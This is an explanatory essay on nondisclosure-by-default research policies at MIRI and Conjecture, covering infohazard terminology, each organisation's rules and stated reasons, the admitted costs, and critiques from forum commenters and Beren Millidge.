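# Nondisclosure-by-default research policies and their effect on the alignment record

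## What nondisclosure by default means and who has practised it

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced artificial intelligence safe, decided to keep most of its research results inside the organisation unless someone there explicitly decided to release them. MIRI called this research "nondisclosed-by-default". In ordinary science, researchers publish what they find by default, and anyone who wants to hold a result back needs a reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, described a common presumption in favour of discovering and spreading knowledge, with accepted exceptions such as national security, trade secrets and the anonymity of patients. Nate Soares (2018), who signed MIRI's announcement on behalf of its staff, wrote that the reason for releasing a result would usually be a specific safety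 benefit that MIRI expected from the release. He granted that people naturally assume a nonprofit does its good by publishing.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. The two overlap, since someone who studies how training shapes a system's goals may also learn how to train systems faster. Without this overlap, there would be little safety argument for keeping alignment results private. Soares thought the two fields were so close that many alignment insights should be treated as possibly useful for capabilities until someone had shown otherwise.

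The alignment record is the body of alignment results, failures and reasoning that people outside the organisations can read. It includes MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI published the method in 2016, and anyone can check the proofs or build on them. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalling how "paranoidly" staff had tried to make sure the result was not dangerous before releasing it. MIRI therefore already screened some results before 2018. Under the new rule, a result that nobody had screened or argued for stayed inside MIRI.

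### What counts as an infohazard

Much of the argument about secrecy relies on the term "infohazard", short for information hazard. Bostrom defined this as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set aside false information, though it can also do damage.

Bostrom then sorted the hazards by how the information travels. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can be enough without the data. A capable developer who thinks of using fission to make a bomb can work out the details, and a demonstration that such a bomb is possible also helps. He also described attention hazards, where the facts are already in the open literature and the harm comes from pointing at them. Someone looking for a way to do damage has many avenues to search, and public discussion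 of the worst ones shortens the search. A clumsy attempt to hide an idea can also draw attention to it, since an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable.

Bostrom's category is wide enough to include film spoilers and a firm's loss of trade secrets to a rival. He also said he was not trying to weigh the harms of information against its many benefits. His paper supplies a vocabulary, and anyone who uses it to justify a secrecy policy has to do that weighing separately.

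Writers on AI safety usually use "infohazard" in a narrower sense than Bostrom's. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, introduced its secrecy policy in a forum post, which noted that people had used the word both for information that harms the person who hears it and for information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads. Conjecture was concerned with the second sense, and specifically with information that could speed the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system able to do most of what people can do. Information that would only embarrass the company did not count. Its examples included code, techniques and theories that make neural networks train faster. They also included letting outsiders know that Conjecture was using, or was only interested in using, a published technique for that purpose, which Bostrom would class as an attention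 hazard.

Two weeks before Conjecture posted its policy, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had objected to this usage. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, Yudkowsky (2022) wanted to keep the word for things a person would rather not be told, such as the ending of a novel. A cheap recipe for nuclear weapons, by contrast, might well benefit the individual who learns it, while society would prefer that nobody knew it. Yudkowsky worried that the "strange and mystical connotations" of the personal sense would attach to a fairly mundane claim about harm to others, and he proposed "exfohazard" for the collective kind. Some writers adopted the new word, but "infohazard" remained common. Below, it has the collective meaning of true information whose spread could cause harm, mainly by speeding up dangerous AI.

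### Three ways to keep research closed

MIRI's nondisclosure policy was the simplest because it covered nearly everything. Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He turned it towards alignment around 2003, after concluding that greater intelligence does not bring greater morality. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealised agents reason and decide. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* dates a further shift, to research that relied more on engineering, to 2017.

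Under the 2018 rule, MIRI's own people decided what to release. They withheld the technical substance of the new work but continued to describe its general aims in public. They could withhold a result without showing that it was dangerous. Soares's reasons included the risk of helping capabilities research and a belief that researchers would think more freely and waste less time on exposition. A harmless result could therefore stay private simply because writing it up was not worth the effort. MIRI also kept open the option of sharing a finding only with other closed safety groups, or with groups it trusted to be careful, and Soares warned that delays might be very long.

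Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022, according to the company's *Our Story*. Leahy and Black had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a group known for building large language models and releasing them freely, so Conjecture's secrecy was a sharp change. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) sorted projects by danger into secret (open to named individuals), private (open to particular groups) and public (open to everyone). The project's leader and an "infohazard coordinator", initially Leahy, assigned the level together. Making a private project public required the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company.

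MIRI's rule had no counterpart to that last requirement, which gave outsiders a say, though only outsiders whom Conjecture had chosen. The three-level sorting also leaned towards secrecy. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities had to start out secret, and if Leahy wanted to refuse a request for secrecy, the burden of proof was on him. Conjecture's policy was therefore similar to MIRI's for the alignment research most closely related to capabilities. Conjecture later reported that many people had voiced support for the policy and that no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar.

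The frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They publish a good deal of alignment research, but they do so as businesses, and what they leave unpublished is subject to ordinary company confidentiality. Bostrom listed the usual means by which firms guard what they know, including nondisclosure agreements, physical security and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving. Under an arrangement of this kind management decides what goes out. An employee who has signed may not pass on what the company has kept back, and it makes no difference whether the material is dangerous, commercially valuable or just unfinished. (Conjecture asked its staff to sign nondisclosure agreements too, but to enforce a policy whose stated scope was danger.)

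Under such a policy, a company releases results when it sees a purpose in doing so. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal training measurements for the first time, according to 央广网's *模型太强而不敢发布* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio. The measurements were of perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text; lower is better. On the scale Pachocki used, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-4 had gone on sale in March 2023, more than three and a half years earlier. Pachocki published the figures when he wanted to propose perplexity as a yardstick for industry safety standards.

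Withholding a model is a separate decision from withholding research. A lab can sell access to a model while keeping its training methods secret, or publish a detailed study of a model that nobody outside may use. The two decisions are harder to separate when the unreleased model is itself the evidence about risk. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe staff who believed the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. A news report of that sort does not let other researchers test whether the staff are right. Even what the labs do publish can be hard to use. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complained that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

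### From 2018 to 2026

- **2018.** MIRI makes most of its research nondisclosed by default.
- **2019.** OpenAI announces its language model GPT-2 and at first withholds the full version.
- **December 2020.** Soares writes that the research push MIRI began in 2017 has "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer have enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there.
- **July 2022.** Conjecture, four months after its founding, publishes its policy on information hazards.
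- **January 2024.** MIRI announces that policy and communications will probably rank above research from now on. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirms the change and gives the reason: growing pessimism that anyone will solve alignment in time.
- **March 2026.** Leahy announces that Conjecture is drawing to a close.
- **July 2026.** The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes the opposite of closure as part of a plan for a treaty between the United States and China. As Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains it, anything that any AI researcher can see, everyone could see, and any experiment that one researcher can run, anyone could run.
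- **November 2026.** Pachocki publishes OpenAI's perplexity figures, and two days later Mills reports the fears about unreleased models.

Both organisations that wrote a secrecy policy for safety reasons have since left the work it was meant to protect, while the frontier labs, whose confidentiality never depended on a safety argument, now have the most capable systems. Secrecy may not be why the two organisations left that work. MIRI's research push began a year before its nondisclosure rule, and most research programmes this ambitious fail whether or not they publish.

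### What is in dispute

Four disagreements about closed research are, at least in principle, open to evidence.

It is hard to tell from outside what these organisations kept out of print. For example, a valuable result that MIRI withheld looks the same to outsiders as one it never had, although later releases and the accounts of former staff can narrow the possibilities somewhat. If the organisations withheld very little, their secrecy would have done little harm to the alignment record, but it would also have protected little.

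Nondisclosure may also affect the quality and speed of research. Soares predicted "a significant net speed-up" from the policy, even after counting substantial costs such as the loss of scientific feedback from researchers elsewhere. Critics of closed research expect those costs to exceed the gain. A fair test would need an estimate of how the same researchers would have done working openly, and nobody ran that comparison.

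The safety argument for nondisclosure depends on capability spillover, which occurs when a published alignment result speeds up capabilities research. If spillover is rare or slight, withholding alignment results adds little safety. Even if it is common, the benefit depends on independent rediscovery. When another group finds the same result without having seen the earlier work, secrecy has only delayed the spread of the idea, and that delay may last anywhere from a few weeks to many years.

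Donors had to decide whether to fund research they could not read, and job candidates whether to work on it. Soares foresaw that donors would find it harder to tell whether MIRI's work was worth supporting. It is less clear whether they relied instead on the researchers' earlier publications, the word of people with inside knowledge, or trust alone, and how well this served them.

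## MIRI's case for keeping its research closed

MIRI announced its policy on 22 November 2018, in a long post that also described new research and advertised for engineers. In the post, Soares wanted only to convey how he was thinking about the decision. He did not claim to have an argument that would convince any rational person in his position, and in places he stated a belief without defending it.

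He gave five reasons. MIRI was in a hurry. Outsiders would gain little from its half-formed ideas. Its researchers would make more progress if they did not stop to explain themselves. Some of their insights might help capabilities research. And they could talk more freely among themselves if MIRI stopped checking ideas for danger before colleagues shared them, and checked only before public release.

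### Urgency and half-formed ideas

MIRI called the aim of its research deconfusion, by which Soares meant becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A ten-year-old, or a good mathematician in 1700, gets stuck on how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and on what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. A twenty-year-old who has learned the work of Georg Cantor and later mathematicians can avoid this confusion without being as clever as Cantor. Soares thought researchers were still confused in this way about what it means for an AI system to optimise something, or for people to aim it at a task. He wanted them to resolve that confusion before anyone built a system powerful enough to make it fatal.

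He expected the work to be serial, because some confusions can't be resolved until others have been. Adding researchers speeds up serial work less than work that can be divided, so the pace of the few people who are already furthest along matters a great deal. He also thought the history of science showed that small communities often make these advances, and that the ideas spread quickly once they are coherent. He believed that most research motivated by concern about AGI already aimed partly to persuade others or build up the field, and MIRI would leave those goals to the people doing that research.

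Soares compared MIRI's work in progress with Michael Faraday's notebooks. Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later read Faraday's work and expressed it in three lines of mathematics. Soares argued that most practical scientists did well to skip the notebooks and wait for the equations, and he put MIRI's current research at the notebook stage at best. He added that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and that people who read MIRI's papers and tried to infer the motive behind them often misunderstood it badly. He concluded from this that those readers had not been getting much out of the papers anyway.

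The comparison is awkward because Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notes private until someone distilled them, the person best able to do so would never have seen them. Half-formed ideas that are useless to nearly everyone may still be worth publishing for one reader whom the author cannot identify in advance. Soares partly allowed for this. He acknowledged that some researchers outside MIRI were trying to clear up the same confusions, and he counted the damage to collaboration with them as a real drawback. He invited them to get in touch or apply for a job, though such an invitation reaches people who already know they are interested.

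Writing for outsiders also takes time. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), the team did less research in the second half of 2016 than it had planned, in part because writing up results and proposals took so long. Soares had called this one of MIRI's main errors of the year, and MIRI planned to spend less time on papers in 2017. But Soares also wrote that the logical induction paper's authors became less confused while writing it. If writing up a result is part of working it out, a team that writes less also loses some research.

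Soares thought that having an audience takes up attention even when nobody is writing for it. He wrote that early scientific work had often come from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because they did not have to keep translating new ideas into other people's language. Many start-up founders, he added, had found secrecy helpful for similar reasons. He did not consider this a major argument on its own, but Ben Pace rated it higher, calling the passage on focus "trivially correct" in the forum discussion under Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, a link to the post. Pace also cited the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck's recollection that three years of isolated work in the 1940s gave him the confidence to ignore fashion. However, Grothendieck was describing solitude, and someone can work alone for years and then publish everything.

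### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

The safety argument concerned what would happen if MIRI succeeded. MIRI hoped to do most of its good by developing a principled theory of how to build AI systems that people can aim, and then teaching it to AI researchers. Soares used two pieces of mathematics to show how differently such a success might turn out.

Computers normally store many numbers with small rounding errors, which can build up over a long calculation. In interval arithmetic, the program carries a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If the input lies between 3.9 and 4.1, the program reports a square root between about 1.97 and 2.03, and the user knows how large the error can be. The rules take careful thought to work out, but discovering them wouldn't speed up the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. A theory of alignment might similarly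 make safe systems possible without much changing the available ways to build powerful ones, in which case MIRI should spread it as widely as it could.

Probability and statistics were central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and specialists still use them to think about their algorithms. The mathematicians who first worked out the rules of chance could hardly have foreseen this. Probability theory alone cannot sort pictures of cats, and a programmer can build a working image classifier while hardly thinking about it. If MIRI's theory turned out to resemble probability in this way, it might one day help someone build a powerful system that nobody knew how to aim. In that case, Soares found it much less clear that releasing the theory widely would do good.

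MIRI did not think it could tell in advance which kind of theory it would find. It was looking for basic concepts about what optimisation is and how a mind of limited size can reason, and a concept that helps one person aim an AI system may help another build a stronger one. The second use may take five or ten years to appear. MIRI's own history includes a small example of how hard such things are to foresee. For 2016 it had predicted only limited progress on how a reasoning system can trust its own reasoning, since it had seen no major advance there for years. Logical induction, which came out of work on a different problem, then settled several of the open questions, and MIRI graded the year's progress "modest-to-strong". That spillover was from one part of alignment theory into another, and Soares gave no case in which MIRI's mathematics had sped up capabilities research. He relied on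 the general tendency of deep scientific ideas to have unexpected uses.

The argument weakens if AGI is near. If deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had already been about to produce AGI in 2018, an abstract theory would have had little time to influence how anyone built it. Most of the value of MIRI's work would then have come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. Soares accepted this, but people at MIRI disagreed about how near AGI was, and he was not willing to commit to a course that was safe only if it was near. His argument from urgency, by contrast, gets stronger the nearer AGI is, because there is more reason to hurry and less reason to guard against a slow spillover. A group that does not know when AGI will arrive can reasonably give some weight to both arguments, but it cannot give full weight to both at once.

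The need for caution also depends on what AGI requires. Under Bensinger's link, the commenter rk suggested that someone could withhold research into the fundamentals of intelligence, in case AGI needs new insights there, and still support work on aligning AGI built with existing methods, which might contribute nothing to a new kind of AI. On this view, Soares's argument covers research like MIRI's, but a group that studies existing neural networks would need a separate argument for secrecy.

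### "Think more freely"

By 2018 the fear of spillover had begun to affect the research itself. Soares reported that many people at MIRI flinched away from insights if they had not thought through the consequences for capabilities, which they usually hadn't because it took so much effort. Someone who intends to publish is in effect looking for ideas that are fine to share with everybody, and so passes over the many that are only probably safe. Soares suspected that most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for might be among these.

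His remedy was to let colleagues think through and discuss a worrying idea at once, and to have MIRI examine the danger only if somebody proposed to release it. He wrote that this helped even when the worry later looked "paranoid or silly".

MIRI tried nondisclosure on a small scale before adopting it for most of its research. It held closed retreats and set aside closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside except, perhaps, after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. The researchers reported that they could "think more freely" there and that their brainstorming ranged further.

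Soares said MIRI had "empirically observed" this. The observations were the researchers' own reports, including his. He did not say how many sessions or people were involved, or compare the ideas from closed rooms with ideas from elsewhere. A retreat also gives people long, uninterrupted hours together, which could explain part of the effect. Worried researchers probably did feel relieved, but the reports don't establish whether they had better ideas.

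Secrecy should bring the most relief at an organisation that encourages its staff to treat insights as dangerous until proven harmless, as MIRI did, because people who think their work is harmless don't have this worry. David Manheim wrote in the discussion under Bensinger's link that the problem was familiar from biosecurity, where people avoid talking in public about how to prevent an attack in case they give someone the idea. The problem he described came from separating what people think about from what they discuss. A secrecy rule lets colleagues discuss these ideas with each other, but not with outsiders.

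A milder rule might have brought the same relief. A group could promise to share nothing until everyone present agrees, and still expect to publish most of what it finds. Soares seems to have doubted that this would be enough. He thought people discover how much effort they spend imagining an audience only after a long time in a closed room, having promised themselves that the conversation "really won't be shared at all anytime soon".

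### Earlier caution at MIRI

MIRI doubted for months whether to release logical induction. A logical inductor is a program that treats each mathematical statement as a share worth a dollar if the statement is true, and adjusts the share prices as it works through proofs. The prices serve as good probabilities because no trader with limited starting money and a reasonably quick betting method can make unlimited profits against them.

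In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant dates the central idea to February 2016, when he noticed it while walking to work. He and a colleague had the core of the result the same day. The team put a lot of effort into cleaning up the theory over the next six months, although the algorithm barely needed to change. For much of that time, the team was "still not sure" whether to make the result public.

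Safety was therefore only part of the reason for the delay. The team also had other work to do on the theory, and Garrabrant does not say how much sooner it would have published without the doubts. MIRI plainly had a low threshold for worry. Salamon remarked in the 2018 post that logical induction contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She recalled similar care over timeless decision theory, an account of rational choice, and called that an even more extreme example. If MIRI had withheld logical induction because of these doubts, the alignment record would lack what MIRI called possibly its most significant technical result up to that point.

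In November 2017, a year before the announcement, Yudkowsky described a much stricter form of secrecy in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. An AI researcher had asked him what a good AGI project would need, and he listed a trustworthy chain of command, research closure, strong operational security, a commitment to the common good, a mindset suited to alignment, and enough resources to compete at the frontier. Research closure meant that the project could confine its code, designs and ideas to a trusted group and would do so by default.

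He graded projects on each requirement. At the "token" level of closure, people accept that some colleagues want to keep things secret, but anyone who holds back a discovery is likely to be told that someone else will publish a similar idea in six months anyway. At the "improving" level, a closed group works inside the project with the leaders' approval, and nobody mistakes caution for boasting or an excuse to avoid writing papers. He considered closure adequate only when everyone on the project understood and agreed with it, and when only the people who needed information had it. If a project with adequate closure merged with one at the improving level, he rated the combination as only improving.

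Yudkowsky set the bar this high because he thought the first project to develop AGI would probably need at least a year before it could safely use its system for even one limited task that would stop others from destroying the world. During that year, anyone who had the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and cause the catastrophe. He also expected that if a careful project's key ideas and lessons leaked, a careless one could use them to build a world-destroying system with a tenth of the labour. He did not explain how he arrived at that figure.

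His argument is for protecting the lead of a project that is close to building AGI. MIRI was not such a project in 2018, and Soares was defending secrecy for theory that nobody could yet use. MIRI's plan also required the theory to reach other people eventually. In a 2017 strategy summary, which a MIRI colleague later quoted beneath Yudkowsky's document, MIRI hoped its research would help developers choose AGI designs that people could understand and align. It intended to share new insights with leading and up-and-coming developers. Under this plan, MIRI could choose when to share a result and with whom, but a result it never shared with anyone would have failed by MIRI's own standard.

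Yudkowsky's document stayed unpublished for years. The colleague who finally posted it explained that MIRI staff had long wanted to release it but had repeatedly failed to produce a revision they were happy with, so they published the draft with light edits. By then MIRI had become less confident about the best path and more convinced that candid public discussion would help. Someone outside MIRI who knew only that the document existed could easily have assumed that MIRI was withholding it because it was dangerous.

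### The admitted costs and the predicted gain

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder.

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, since it would have fewer chances to try out a collaboration.
- It would lose some of the benefit of speeding up researchers elsewhere by sharing insights with them as they arose.
- It would get fewer ideas and less criticism from visitors, remote scholars and other outside researchers.
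- It would have more trouble raising money, because donors would see less of the work.
- It would bear the social costs and the administrative burden of keeping secrets.

He expected workshops, fellowships and internships to offset some of the damage to recruitment, because staff could get to know candidates there without publishing anything. MIRI was running four-and-a-half-day workshops with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, for computer scientists who MIRI's recruiter thought were probably good enough to hire. It had also taken on 30 summer fellows and six interns that year. He was not very worried about failing to speed up other researchers, for the reasons he had given about half-formed ideas. He thought MIRI would probably bear the drawbacks for feedback, funding and administration "in full".

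These drawbacks had kept MIRI from closing most of its research years earlier. But by 2018, outreach seemed less like MIRI's particular strength, and money seemed less scarce. MIRI had raised $2,285,200 in 2016, 44% more than in 2015.

Some readers thought Soares had overlooked some of the policy's drawbacks. Donald Hobson, commenting on Bensinger's link post, pointed to people who might join MIRI in five years. They were learning the field from its published work and finding out whether they were suited to it, and Hobson thought even rough notes would help them, once MIRI was confident the notes were safe. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited impact, granted that the policy might be beneficial but expected that duplicating MIRI's insights would be frustrating. Soares had conceded more generally that the longer MIRI waited to share a result, the more likely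 others were to find it independently and the less time anyone would have to build on it.

Duplicated work can be useful. In the same discussion, John Maxwell cited a NASA practice in which three teams write the same software separately and the finished system uses the majority result, since three teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. Maxwell thought several independent AI safety teams might protect against shared errors in a similar way. But NASA benefits by running the three versions side by side, and nobody can compare a theory with the others if one team keeps it to itself.

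Pace thought that keeping research closed was "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building up the field, but sensible for an organisation that cared only about making research progress itself. Soares defended the policy on the latter ground. He predicted a "significant net speed-up" in MIRI's own progress but didn't say when it would come or how large it would be. In support, he said only that MIRI had already found it helpful to let researchers have insights first and sort out publication afterwards. Slower work elsewhere would not count against his prediction, since it covered only MIRI.

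MIRI's annual reviews included a rough measure of its progress. MIRI predicted how much progress it would make in each research area and then graded itself. For 2016, it gave itself "sizable" for reasoning about unproved mathematical statements and "limited" for making AI systems tolerant of error. Similar grades from the closed years could show whether MIRI believed it was making faster progress, but not how much progress it would have made if its research had stayed open.

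Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), published six days after the announcement, described MIRI as the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences. MIRI would have to supply most of that data.

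## Conjecture's case for sorting research by danger

Conjecture set out to hide only the dangerous part of its work. At its launch, it told forum readers that its founders and early staff were mostly EleutherAI alumni and formerly independent researchers. It studied large language models, and Leahy thought anyone doing serious alignment work on them would almost certainly stumble on ways to make them more powerful. A model that doesn't do what its user wants is less useful, so fixing that may also remove an obstacle to capabilities.

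At first Conjecture's position sounded much like MIRI's. In its launch announcement in April 2022, Conjecture called its publication model "non-disclosure-by-default" and promised an internal review of everything it shared. Leahy explained that EleutherAI, as a public community, had struggled to contain risky information. He wanted publishing to be deliberate, not as hard as possible, since nobody can take information back once it is released, and a default of silence would give people time to decide.

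### Why Conjecture published its rules

Conjecture published the detailed rules on 29 July in *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), a forum post that reproduced the company's internal document. It wanted outsiders to hold it to the policy ("shame on us if we break this principle"). It also hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, so that researchers at different organisations could talk freely, knowing what the others were allowed to pass on. Finally, it wanted criticism of the policy. The draft's reviewers, who included Yudkowsky and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, had disagreed about parts of it.

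Publication made Conjecture only partly accountable. Outsiders could notice if it released a technique for training networks faster, but not if it marked something harmless as secret.

Conjecture kept some projects secret from its own staff too, and justified this with a calculation. If each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability $p$, and people leak independently, the chance that $n$ people all keep them is $p^n$. For 30 people, that chance is 74% if each person is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable. For five people who are each 95% reliable, it is 77%. The reliabilities were illustrative, and colleagues probably don't leak independently, but the chance of a leak still rises with every person told.

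However, Conjecture recognised that researchers work better when they share. It wrote that 99% of ideas are "brain food", valuable only when passed around. It also thought one secret was easier to keep track of than a hundred, so it preferred to restrict whole projects or code repositories rather than single insights. It accepted that this would hide more than necessary.

### Who may know what

| Level | Who may know | How someone new gets in | How it moves towards publication |
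|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list, always including the infohazard coordinator | A member proposes the person and the others may object; the coordinator settles disputes and has a final veto | Every member and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as Conjecture or another safety organisation | Someone who knows checks the newcomer's group, explains the limits and tells colleagues afterwards | Every member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
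| Public | Anyone | No procedure | Already public; Conjecture treats this as irreversible |

When a project starts, its leader and the coordinator discuss what it covers, what has already been written about it, who knows about it and who should, and then choose a level. A secret or private project also needs an access document, which lists the people or groups who know and any details they may discuss more widely. Everything else connected with a secret project is secret.

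Conjecture told staff to share restricted information by word of mouth and to keep it out of writing where possible. This lowers the risk of a leak, but a team that later wants to publish will have fewer notes to work from.

Someone on a secret project could tell colleagues only that they were on one. Ideally, people who didn't need to know would be unaware of how many such projects there were. But if anyone asked directly, staff were to admit that they followed a policy of hiding some things and explain why.

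Conjecture would dismiss anyone who leaked a secret on purpose, including senior leaders. The coordinator, Leahy, could decide alone whether a leak was deliberate, but had to be open about the verdict with everyone who knew the secret. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would decide. Conjecture promised to be lenient about mistakes, especially in the first months, because it wanted people to report them quickly. It designed the policy mainly to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to later policies.

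### An invented finding

Suppose a Conjecture researcher is working on a public project about how language models store facts. She notices that many units in the network duplicate one another early in training, and that a small change to their starting values prevents this. In a quick test, the network reaches the same accuracy in two-thirds of the time.

Conjecture presumes that any new technique for faster training is dangerous, so a researcher who finds one tells only her project leader and Leahy. She asks to start a secret project, and Leahy must accept unless he can show that the case is too complicated to decide at once. The access document names the three of them, and she moves her notes to a folder that only they can open. The original project stays public, and her teammates continue working on it without knowing what she found.

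She then wants help from a colleague who knows more about optimisation. She asks the project leader, tells the other members and waits for objections. Even if nobody objects, Leahy can refuse, though he is meant to do so only if he has private information that the colleague would be a bad choice. That week, at a meeting of alignment researchers, a stranger mentions a very similar idea. She may find out how far he has got but may not discuss her own work with him, even if she never gets another chance. Conjecture's guidance covered a nearly identical situation and called the delay "a feature and not a bug".

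A larger test shows that the speed-up disappears in big networks. The finding is now harmless, and publishing it would save other people from trying the same thing. To publish it, she first needs every member and Leahy to agree to move it from secret to private, and then needs every member and the outside reviewers to agree to make it public. That is a lot of work for a negative result, so it could easily stay secret simply because nobody takes the time to release it. Conjecture asked project leaders to update their access lists every quarter, but no secret expired on a set date.

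If the speed-up had held, the new project would have stayed secret. Conjecture could also have closed the original project if that line of research had come to look dangerous enough. It could not have recalled anything already published, and it warned that reclassifying public work might draw attention to that work.

### Sorting compared with a blanket rule

MIRI's researchers could discuss a worrying idea freely and wait to consider its danger until someone proposed releasing it. Conjecture's researchers had to consider the danger at the start of every project, and a cautious answer meant withholding the finding from colleagues as well as outsiders.

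Sorting research by danger meant Conjecture could publish more. A project with no apparent connection to capabilities could be public from its first day, whereas at MIRI someone had to argue for each release. This difference matters most for safe but unremarkable work, because few people will argue for releasing it.

Sorting only works if people choose the right level, and Conjecture doubted that they could. It wrote that some infohazards do little harm if they get out and others do a great deal, and that it is usually unclear beforehand which are which. Its default of secrecy for doubtful projects reduces the chance of releasing something dangerous, but it also leads people to hide more work that is harmless. They are less likely to notice these mistakes because few people know about any one project and only the coordinator knows about all of them. MIRI's rule also hid harmless work, but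 MIRI did not present what it withheld as dangerous.

### What readers objected to

Commenters on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* worried mainly about speed. One from Lightcone, the organisation that runs the LessWrong forum, disliked the requirement that every member agree before a secret could be relaxed to private, and wanted one person to own the decision. Another noticed that this requirement gets harder to meet as more people learn the secret. The Lightcone commenter also expected the outside reviewers to make the process take months instead of days, and suggested asking them to commit to answering within perhaps a month.

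The same reader feared that the coordinator would become a bottleneck and proposed deadlines, such as a same-day answer about whether a researcher could share a private project with a particular person. They also thought Leahy would find it hard to plan strategy if nobody else knew all the secrets relevant to it, and recommended that at least two people know everything. Conjecture had named Alfour, Black and Adam Shimi as successors to the role, in that order, but naming successors would not help Leahy plan while he was still coordinator.

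Nobody from Conjecture replied under the post. One reader asked for a report on how the policy was working after about six months, and said that Conjecture might have trouble writing one without leaking something.

In a separate forum discussion, a reader who wanted help deciding whether an idea was dangerous complained that Conjecture had instead written a process document. It set out whom staff should consult and what they should record, but apart from five examples it left the judgement to project leaders and the coordinator. All five examples concern faster training, so they offer little help with, say, a method that makes an already trained model better at planning. The reader wondered whether Conjecture was keeping fuller criteria private. Conjecture had acknowledged part of the gap in the policy itself, promising to write better guidelines for choosing a level after some months of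 trial.

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, proposed criteria that would leave far less secret. Millidge had worked at Conjecture, though the essay names no organisation. He would let people call a finding infohazardous only with strong evidence that it meets all four of these conditions:

- It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
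- It works on real systems at scale.
- The machine learning community does not already know it.
- It is purely about capabilities, with no implications for safety.

Conjecture's rules would have the researcher with the faster training method hide it before testing it, while Millidge's would require the large test before she could call it an infohazard. Millidge had often heard people describe an idea as very dangerous, and later learned that it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. They hadn't searched the literature or tried the idea because they thought it was dangerous. This is one person's recollection and includes no count of cases, but people had told Millidge the ideas they were keeping secret.

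A commenter replied that the test at scale was too strict. An early piece of a new kind of AI might look useless on existing systems, just as the first parts of a rocket don't improve any aeroplane. The commenter preferred to ask whether capabilities researchers were going to find the idea anyway. If so, an alignment researcher could often work on something else until the capabilities researchers published it. This avoids having to prove the danger, but it requires a forecast of other people's research, which is no easier to check.

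Conjecture and Millidge also disagreed about the social effects of secrecy. Conjecture thought that people normally lost social standing by keeping a secret, and wanted them to lose none. It told staff that access to secrets was no sign of status, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. Millidge had seen secrets raise people's standing, since someone with an infohazardous idea appears both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can show that the idea is bad. He also warned that leaders could justify a decision by appealing to reasons too dangerous to share. Conjecture's policy offered some protection against inflated claims, since the coordinator saw every secret project, but much less against the coordinator's own mistakes.

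Millidge doubted that a trusted circle could make up for the lost feedback, because he expected its members to be swamped with requests and thought most of the insights alignment needs would come from people outside it. A commenter on *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a forum post linking to his essay, objected that a few outlier ideas, such as quantum mechanics or information theory, account for most of a field's progress. If that is right, Conjecture could in principle have prevented most of the harm by hiding very little. But it would have had to recognise the rare important ideas early, when they look much like the many that fail.

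### Rules for the whole field

Conjecture's policy offered other organisations a detailed model, but it bound only Conjecture's own staff and collaborators. The same ideas circulate among many organisations and independent researchers. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who later gave Conjecture feedback on its draft policy, had called for a shared approach in *Needed: AI infohazard policy* (2020).

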